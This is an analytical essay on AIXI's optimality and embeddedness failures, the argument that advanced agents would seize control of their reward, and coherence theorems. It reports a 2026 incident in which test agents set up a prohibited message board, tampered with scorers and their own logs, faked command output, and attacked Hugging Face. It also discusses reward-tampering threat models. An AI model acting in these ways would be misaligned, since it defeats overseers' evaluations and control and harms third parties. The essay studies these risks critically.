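
Hutter intended AIXI as a gold standard for artificial general intelligence with almost no adjustable parameters. In 2007 he and Shane Legg proposed a matching measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted as AIXI weights them. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises this average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. In the toy example, an agent that always pulls left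 does better than AIXI in S.

Another result, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, does not seem to depend on averaging. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* reports a proof of this result and describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. AIXI also learns, in the sense that its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, but this guarantee does not cover actions it never takes.

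### A prior that threatens hell

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice matters little for prediction. Translating programs from one machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. This is because an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed.

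Leike and Hutter's main example, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy. For the policy "always pull left", they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent keeps pulling left. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

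Let ε be 0.01 and measure value as average reward per step. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent is 99 per cent confident that deviating leads to hell. Even if deviating led to the maximum reward under ξ, its value would be at most 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, or about 0.01. Once the agent has learned that the left lever gives a reward of 0.5, carrying on has a value of 0.5, so it pulls left.

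More experience does not help, because the two hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that keeps pulling left. After a million pulls it is still 99 per cent confident in the hell hypothesis. If the right lever actually pays 1, the agent loses half the available reward for its whole life. The robot that was 99.9 per cent sure of itself could change its mind after a second shutdown order, but this agent never sees any evidence against its belief. It has reason to try something else only if the reward it expects from the left lever falls to about 0.01.

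Such a prior can come from a machine that isn't very exotic. For ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, because the translation has to include a description of the policy.

The resulting behaviour can be very poor. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. It averages a third per bit, while an agent that guesses at random averages a half. An agent that looks only one step ahead learns to predict the sequence, because when it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong, changing that guess can't lower the reward it expects for that step.

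Another construction, for agents with a fixed lifetime, makes every policy equally good. For a lifetime of one step, the prior gives each environment the same weight as a copy with the levers swapped, so both levers have the same expected reward. For longer lifetimes, the prior does this separately at every step, so what the agent learns at one step doesn't help it choose at the next.

### What remains of the optimality results

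These priors make the Legg-Hutter score depend on the machine too. Suppose an AIXI built on one machine chooses left as its first action. Another machine's prior could give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where that action leads to hell and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Under that prior, the AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also show that every computable policy, including "do nothing", has a near-maximal intelligence score under some machine's prior.

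A theorem in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class of environments that contains all the computable ones. If a rival policy acts differently from a given policy after some history, the class contains a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the given policy would, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot dominate the given policy. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that always pulls left. Pareto optimality may still be necessary for optimality, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claimed, but it does not distinguish AIXI from other agents.

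Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine. They still allow that AIXI might serve as a gold standard relative to a particular machine. Their work doesn't show that AIXI would usually be dogmatic, because the dogmatic priors, like the counterexamples to Adam, are constructed to produce the failure. The prover picks a policy first and then builds a machine that enforces it. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen.

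The underlying problem is too little exploration, and some agents avoid it. In an MDP where the agent can always get from any state to any other, no mistake is permanent, and a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon keeps growing eventually learns to act optimally. For the full class of environments, Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that explores deliberately. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero for any choice of universal machine. But that value is measured from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal because it can do nothing better. BayesExp must also take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

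### An agent outside the world

The choice of machine affects AIXI's initial beliefs, but AIXI is also limited in which environments it can consider. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that although a program can approximate the mixture ξ from below, AIXI itself is harder to compute. AIXI therefore does not consider any world that contains an AIXI agent.

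A standard theorem guarantees that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives the true environment positive weight, a condition known as a grain of truth. When two AIXI agents meet, each lies outside the other's prior, so the theorem doesn't apply and nothing guarantees that they will learn to predict each other, though they might.

Defining AIXI outside its world matters even when it is the only agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and does not expect the game to alter his mind. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so other things in that world can read, change or destroy it.

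Suppose a machine runs for ten steps and earns 0.6 each time it pulls its right lever and 0.2 each time it pulls its left. On the first step only, it can instead press a button that pays 1 but rewires it to pull the left lever from then on. Pulling the right lever at every step earns 6, while pressing the button earns 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. AIXI's formula assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, so an AIXI that trusted what it knew about the levers would value the button at 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4 and press it.

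AIXI can represent this danger indirectly. Its prior includes environments in which pressing the button makes both levers give a reward of 0.2, which is the same loss the rewiring would cause. Seeing the button ruin other machines could lead AIXI to give these environments more weight. But AIXI has no hypothesis in which something changes its policy, and it cannot learn about the rewiring from its own experience until it is too late to avoid it.

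### Letting programs generate the actions

An obvious repair is to let the same programs generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent under the name joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's weights to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, then plans with the resulting predictions.

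Joint AIXI's own actions still come from a process that no program in its class describes, so Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They used a very simple environment in which the reward copies the action, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. For some choice of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because its mixture includes the copying environment with a fixed weight, and the probability can never fall below that weight.

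Rescaling the model's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 makes its predictions converge to certainty in every deterministic environment in the class that keeps running, even if an adversary picks the actions. The original probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop without producing another symbol. For example, the model might give 0.6 to a 1, 0.1 to a 0 and 0.3 to nothing at all, and rescaling the first two gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Whether a similar result holds for random environments is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

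The negative theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions, so it might never produce the sequences on which it fails. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

### Making room for agents of the same kind

A more thorough repair enlarges the set of worlds so that it includes worlds that contain the agent. Researchers at MIRI invented a device for this called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above a given number, even if that program also queries the oracle.

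This seems to invite a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong. The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. Here it answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where random answers are allowed. The MIRI researchers proved that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

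Meulemans and colleagues combine such oracles with the idea behind joint AIXI. Their agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions and percepts. They prove that a universe containing one or more of these agents is among those the agents consider, if the rest of the universe can also run on a machine with the oracle. The agents' predictions of themselves and each other then converge. Meulemans and colleagues also offer an alternative oracle that is closer to Solomonoff's method, but all agents using it must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

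An agent of this kind treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes that a near-copy will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected value of 3q and defecting has an expected value of q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice.

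The repair does not remove dogmatic beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response. They think the problem may get worse, because an embedded agent can treat its own deviation from the policy as evidence that it is in a low-reward universe.

Not every version avoids the rewiring button, either. A version that optimises its whole future replaces its predictions of its own actions with the policy it is choosing, so it can make the same mistake as AIXI. A version that optimises only a few steps and relies on self-prediction after that could foresee the loss, if it had learned what the button does.

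### AIXI as the limit of intelligence

Some of the sharpest criticism of AIXI comes from people who defend it. Hutter co-wrote the papers on bad priors, embeddedness failures and the repair, as well as *From AGI to ASI*, which calls the framework today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. Genewein and colleagues argue that extrapolating from current systems may mislead us about superintelligence, and that a theoretical upper bound offers another approach. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building engines. AIXI also covers a much wider range of environments than standard theories of reinforcement learning.

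They acknowledge that AIXI is uncomputable and falls outside the class of environments it considers, and that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours. They note that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant, because translating a program from one machine to another adds only a constant to its length, but accept that the choice may matter in practice.

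Leike and Hutter's results are a strong objection to describing AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence, as Genewein and colleagues do. A constant of seven bits was enough to stop an agent from ever exploring. Each universal Turing machine defines its own continuum with its own endpoint, and an agent at the top of one can be near the bottom of another. The comparison with thermodynamics is also too generous, because the limit on an engine's efficiency does not depend on the engineer's choice of notation. AIXI is better understood as an exact account of optimal action under a given prior. That account is still useful because it separates the problem of choosing a prior from the problems of learning and planning.

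The link to current AI systems is even looser. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text approximates Solomonoff's method, and that adding planning would bring it closer to AIXI, though they call such arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Meulemans and colleagues point out that their own agents perform exact Bayesian updates on a single unbroken history, whereas developers train models by gradient descent on batches of data. It is an open problem whether such training can approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior well enough.

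### Safety conclusions that need the ideal agent

AIXI learns the consequences of the actions it takes, and its prior can keep it from ever taking the informative ones. It therefore does not support the inference that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually discover the truth about its situation, including what its off switch does and what its designers want.

AIXI's formula implies that it would be careless about its own hardware, because it does not represent itself as part of the world. This is no reason to expect carelessness from real systems. A trained model can learn about computers and power supplies from text, and it can predict its own future behaviour. AIXI is also not evidence that advanced agents will protect themselves from modification, because none of its hypotheses include being modified. Claims that superintelligent agents will predict each other accurately, and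 perhaps cooperate as a result, depend on the oracle or on a real substitute that nobody has yet shown to work.

The conflict between safe behaviour and guaranteed learning depends much less on the idealisation. Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors can affect Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, not just AIXI. Exploration is also dangerous for agents that don't use Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. With no other information, it cannot find out which is which without a 50 per cent chance of permanent failure, however much computing power it has. It can avoid that risk only if its designers tell it about the doors, or if it can watch someone else go through one.

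## The argument that advanced agents will seize control of their reward

AIXI considers every computable explanation of its rewards, including ones in which the rewards come from a sensor it could tamper with. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that any advanced agent that thought about its reward in this way would probably take control of whatever delivers the reward and defend it against people, with catastrophic results. This is an informal argument, not a theorem, and it rests on six numbered assumptions, several of which contain the word "likely".

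### The box and the camera

The paper's main example assumes away the problem of measuring what people want. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

Cohen explained the example in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent can form at least two hypotheses about its reward. The "distal" hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. Both fit everything the agent has observed as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

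| | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Box hypothesis predicts | Camera hypothesis predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper with "1" on it | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

If the agent starts with odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the box hypothesis, a million ordinary days won't change them, because both hypotheses predict every reward on those days equally well, but one day with the paper rules out the box hypothesis.

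The agent would then try to keep the camera pointed at a 1 forever. Cohen and Hutter argue, in an article republished by The Decoder, that it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, and would leave people without the energy they need to live. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 a year for a million years, or nothing if something destroys the camera at the start. Cutting the chance of destruction from one in a million to one in ten million adds 0.9 to its expected total, so it has a reason to build extra defences even though it is already almost certain to succeed. For an agent that cares only about the next five years, the same defences add less than 0.000005.

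The interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't simply rewrite its own memory to show the highest reward. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would still have to secure the computer against them.

### The six assumptions

In his essay *AI x-risk greater than 35%*, Cohen restates the assumptions using the paper's numbering. The first four lead the agent to test the two hypotheses and adopt the camera's number as its goal. With the last two, pursuing that goal leads to catastrophe.

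| | Assumption, in brief | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | The argument fails, though the agent might stumble on tampering by trial and error |
| 2 | It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on them | The argument fails for agents that avoid risky experiments |
| 3 | It is not likely to have a large initial bias against the camera hypothesis | The argument fails unless the agent plans very far ahead |
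| 4 | Testing the two hypotheses costs little according to both | The argument weakens, because an accident could settle the question |
| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | The agent still wants control but may have no way to get it |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one at any game it can win | The agent may try to take control, but people may be able to stop it |

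### Whether the agent wants reward

None of the six assumptions explicitly states that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, which is the premise Turner rejected. In a comment on Turner's essay, Cohen wrote that assumption 1 was meant to include this premise, in that the agent *will* form hypotheses about its environment, including about where its reward comes from. He regretted not making this clearer.

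Cohen defends the premise with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and then raise it. He infers that an agent can't be extremely good at earning reward in general without trying to earn it. An agent that has found this strategy useful in games should consider using it elsewhere too. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the agent ultimately cares about the score or just likes winning.

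But what the agent aims at does matter once it can tamper with its reward. A player who likes winning treats the score as evidence of how well the game is going, so if someone sticks a piece of paper over the scoreboard, the player concludes that the scoreboard is wrong. Similarly, an agent that cared about the state of the world would learn from the paper test that its camera can be fooled, and would have no reason to change its goal. The test refutes the box hypothesis only for an agent designed to aim at whatever produces the number it receives. One commenter compared an agent that cares about the world to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than meditation but refuses them because they would change what he wants.

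Cohen answers such comparisons by saying that people are not pure reinforcement learners. Evolution gave them instincts that no reward taught them, so it isn't surprising that they don't pursue reward at all costs. This reply is reasonable, but it also limits his argument, because language models aren't pure reinforcement learners either. They learn to predict human text before their developers train them with rewards, and they may acquire goals from that text.

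This argument fails without the premise that the agent aims at reward, but an agent could still have other reasons to seize the reward machinery. The same commenter quoted Quintin Pope's remark that an AI might want control of its reward button to stop people from changing its values. That would be a case of instrumental convergence, and it needs a separate argument about the agent's goals.

### When a test is worth its cost

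Assumptions 2, 3 and 4 reduce to a single comparison. Suppose that honest work gives the agent a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would give it 1 per step, and running the paper test would reduce its total reward by 0.1. Let p be the probability it assigns to the camera hypothesis and n the number of steps it has left. A rational agent runs the test if p × 0.4 × n is greater than 0.1. If p is 50 per cent, one remaining step is enough. If p is 1 per cent, the agent needs more than 25 steps.

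An agent with AIXI's prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. If the camera hypothesis takes ten bits more to describe than the box hypothesis, the test is worthwhile only if more than 256 steps remain. If it takes 30 bits more, about 270 million steps must remain. Assumption 3 can therefore be somewhat wrong without much effect on an agent that plans far ahead.

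Cohen accepts that assumption 3 fails for a chess program. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess is far simpler than one that also has to describe the Earth and a computer on it that simulates chess games. He expects the difference in complexity to be much smaller for agents that do economically useful work, because they need to know about cameras and computers anyway. That seems plausible as a claim about which hypotheses such agents can consider, but nobody has measured how much weight a trained system gives them.

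One interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen pointed out that a slightly modified camera hypothesis could still fit the data, with the reward equal to what the camera sees unless someone has marked it as invalid. But each such exception makes the hypothesis more complicated, so enough of them might make the agent dismiss it. He said he would like people to investigate this.

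Assumption 4 fails for agents with short horizons, as Cohen accepts, because a test then uses up a larger share of the time they care about. It can fail for long horizons too. Suppose the test carries a 1 per cent chance that people will notice it and switch the agent off for good. The possible loss then grows with n as fast as the possible gain, so testing is worthwhile only if p is above about 1.5 per cent, however many steps remain. Cohen thinks that a brilliant agent will usually find a test that sacrifices less reward, and that anyone who claims none exists bears the burden of proof.

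Even if no deliberate test is worth running, the agent may get the evidence by accident. If a smudge on the lens makes the camera read an 8 as a 3, the reward will match the camera's reading, not the number on the box. Discouraging experiments can therefore delay the agent's discovery, but can't reliably prevent it. Cohen's essay mentions building agents that stop learning as a more reliable option.

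Cohen designed a "pessimistic" agent for which assumption 2 fails. He notes that developers already train some systems to stay close to human behaviour, which may also make the assumption fail, but he expects this training to become much less useful once agents are generally better than people.

### From tampering to catastrophe

An agent with an incentive to control its camera is dangerous only if it can take control and keep it. To make assumption 5 false, Cohen designed a system in which an AI and its human operator stay in a sealed room until a task ends, and the AI is designed to maximize only the rewards earned during that task. He doubts that many developers would accept the inconvenience.

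The obvious objection to assumption 6 is that other AI systems could guard the agent. Cohen replies that guards trained on reward would have the same weakness. A much more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply assumes that the guards also aim at reward, so it adds no support for that premise.

Cohen used the assumptions to estimate the risk of catastrophe if developers deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. He assigned a deliberately generous chance to each way humanity might survive, such as effective laws. These added up to 61 per cent, leaving at least 39 per cent for catastrophe. Only 10 of the 61 points came from the possibility that every dangerous agent would break at least one of the six assumptions. Many groups might build such agents, and one that satisfied all six assumptions would be enough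 for catastrophe.

However, the estimate treats the catastrophe as certain if all six assumptions hold. A commenter wrote that the assumptions seemed to show only that advanced agents may interfere with their rewards, and asked how the "catastrophic consequences" followed. If there were a 20 per cent chance that they didn't follow, Cohen's minimum would fall from 39 to about 31 per cent.

### Headlines and a proposed ban

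In September 2022 the paper reached the general press. Motherboard's headline, quoted in Vice's *DeepMind says it had nothing to do with research paper*, was "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists* included "soon" in its headline, although the argument does not imply a date. Cohen later told Hear This Idea that agents this advanced could plausibly be another 80 years away, though he thought that unlikely. *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future* (Das, 2022) opened by reporting a "high probability" that advanced AI may wipe out humanity, without stating any conditions in that sentence.

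BroBible's headline, *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will 'Likely' Eliminate Humanity*, leaves out the conditions attached to the claim. The article itself quotes Cohen as writing that "under the conditions we have identified" a catastrophe is "not just possible, but likely".

The researchers' own publicity made the result easier to over-read. Cohen and Hutter's popular article says early on that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent, but mentions the "handful of plausible assumptions" only several paragraphs later. In his essay, Cohen also wrote that professional computer scientists had certified the argument as valid, meaning that it had passed peer review. Commenters objected that reviewers often miss mistakes. Even a perfect review would not have shown that real agents satisfy the assumptions.

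Two years later, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues used the argument in a policy proposal, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They write that if people give an advanced AI the objective of maximising its reward and might withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the loop "if it has the opportunity". Their wording is much closer to the 2022 argument than the headlines were, because they state that the agent aims at reward and leave open whether it could succeed.

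The proposal also extends this incentive to all "long-term planning agents", meaning systems that plan over long periods far better than people can, whether or not they learn from reward. The box example requires a kind of uncertainty that an agent with a fixed goal and no reward signal doesn't have, so the case against such an agent has to rest on instrumental convergence.

Cohen and colleagues recommend that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, partly because testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a statement from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, explains that testers might have to give a system a chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. A ban can be reasonable even if the catastrophe is far from certain, and this one targets long-term planning, which the argument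 does depend on. *Position* (2025), which argues for regulating AI agents according to how autonomously they act, cites the proposal only as one sign of growing concern among researchers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers discussed reward tampering well before there were many examples of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguished tampering with the program that computes a reward from tampering with the human feedback used to train that program. It cited a 1954 experiment in which scientists directly stimulated the pleasure centres of rats' brains. AI agents now often work in the same file system as the program that scores them, so changing the scorer can be easier than doing the task.

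The largest known case began in an OpenAI cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents had to break into programs and capture secret "flags". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an examination of about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July 2026, by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. One agent decided its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board, which was supposed to be impossible. Within four hours, agents using the board had worked out how the test generated its flags, which gave them the answer to any task.

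The agents kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and thought the automatic scorer would fail anyone who obviously cheated. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this. The agents tried to tamper with the scorer and with the records of their own actions. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent deliberately faked the output of a command, though all the fakes that investigators saw were easily spotted tests.

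According to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them (58 per cent) joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys. This matters for Cohen's argument because an agent that studies the scorer has separated success at the task from the process that records it, while one that steals answers is still trying to produce what the test asks for.

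The agents also ran experiments on that process. They built "tripwires" that would report how the scorer behaved, and recruited "sacrificial" agents to trigger the tripwires by ending their own runs early. This is good evidence for assumptions 1 and 2, at least in a computing environment, because the agents formed hypotheses about what determined their score and gave up runs to test them. It also supports assumption 4, since the group could spread the loss from a test over hundreds of members.

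It is weaker evidence that each agent was maximising its own reward. An agent with that goal would not normally give up its run to inform others. In the LessWrong discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader noted that recruiters targeted agents that had nearly used up their budgets or thought they were already disqualified. Those agents had little to lose, so their behaviour doesn't rule out self-interest, but it fits at least as well with a wish to see the group beat the test.

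The agents also did not behave like long-term planners. Cohen argued that small-scale tampering would be a poor strategy, because people would notice and shut the agent down before it had secured its reward. These agents tampered on a large scale without securing anything beyond the test. That makes sense if they were pursuing only the current task, since a shutdown afterwards would not affect it. They were also less likely to be caught than Cohen assumed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

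METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written before the attack, drew a similar distinction. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. So there is plenty of evidence that agents exploit their scoring, but almost none that they plan to control it indefinitely.

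ExploitGym's rates probably overstate how often agents attack their scorers in ordinary work. Agents in the test were told to hack, and a LessWrong reader cited the full report's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs could not be broken in the intended way. Still, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking (earning a high score in ways the designers did not intend) as "a common problem in training and evaluations".

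The investigators inferred motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour. They could not run new experiments on the internal model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had locked it away. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, shortly after OpenAI's first account of the attack, METR had called for deeper investigations of serious incidents to establish what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced them. For Cohen's argument, the most useful experiment would be to give trained agents a chance to raise their recorded score while plainly leaving the task undone, without instructing them to score well, and count how many took it.

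## Coherence theorems and the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility

AIXI, the robot in the off-switch game and Tarsney's random agents all maximise expected utility. Many writers on AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will do the same, because any other agent will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. They usually cite "coherence theorems" as proof.

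### The theorem and its axioms

The best known of these theorems comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability (a certain outcome counts as a lottery too). An agent's preferences match the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

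- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. This holds for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
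- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

Suppose an agent likes a trip to Rome best and staying at home least, and is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a 70 per cent chance of Rome (with home otherwise). If Rome has a utility of 1 and home 0, Paris has a utility of 0.7. The axioms then require the agent to be indifferent between a coin toss for Paris or home and a 35 per cent chance of Rome (again with home otherwise). The utilities summarise preferences that the agent already has, and the theorem is not about losses.

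### Money pumps

Separate arguments, known as money pumps, describe how an agent with incoherent preferences can lose money. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each strongly enough to pay £1 for the swap. It starts with A and £10. It pays £1 each time to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, which leaves it with A and £7. A trader could repeat this until the agent ran out of money.

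An agent that knows which swaps are coming can escape this simple version by looking ahead. It can see that taking C would lead it to swap C for A, so it stops at B with £9, which it prefers to its starting point. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore considers agents that know in advance what decisions they will face, and argues that rational preferences must satisfy all four axioms.

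### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

The argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility has two premises. The first is that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none, unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. Writers who accept this argument often add that such AI will seek power and resist shutdown.

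In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who claimed to have derived the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all point to the same core properties. Thornley checked the theorems such writers cite and found that none establishes the premise.

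| Result | What it establishes | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms match expected utility | Dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
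| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility under some probabilities | Agents with incomplete or intransitive preferences |

A commenter replied with a short money-pump theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving between any two states of the world, and never loses money overall on a round trip. If it would pay to go from the first state to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to return to the first. The commenter acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every pair of states. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles.

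By the end of the exchange they agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious error. The commenter thought a summary in English can't list every assumption. That is true, but completeness is the assumption most in doubt here, and readers who don't know about it will think the theorem covers every agent.

### Thornley's rule

An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If they still have no preference when the dollar is added, they have a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

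Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of the others. These preferences contain no cycle. If the agent were instead indifferent between B and each of the others, transitivity would make A− at least as good as A, which contradicts its preference for A. According to Thornley, Omohundro ignored completeness and so assumed that the absence of cycles guaranteed a full ranking.

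Suppose the agent can take A now, or give it up and then choose between B and A−. If it settled each gap by tossing a coin, it would end up with A− a quarter of the time, even though it could have had A. Thornley's rule prevents this because the agent never chooses an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down.

| First choice | Second choice | Result | Does the rule allow it? |
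|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | None | A | Yes |
| Give up A | B | B | Yes |
| Give up A | A− | A− | No, because the agent turned down A |

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences here, because the agent does not prefer A− to B. To prove this in general, Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the second choice were between A− and a cracked egg. The rule would forbid both options, but an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken A at the start.

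The agent also has to remember which options it turned down. A system that keeps no memory between conversations could give up A in one and accept A− in the next.

### Reasons to close the gaps

Some defenders of the coherence argument reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences has good reason to remove them. Suppose an agent holds A− and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A. If it trades only for things it strictly prefers, it refuses the first swap and never gets A. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't turned down A before it refuses. The agent keeps what it had, so this isn't a money pump, but refusing is still a dominated strategy. An agent that compared whole plans would accept the first swap, and could then keep B or trade it for A without having to rank them.

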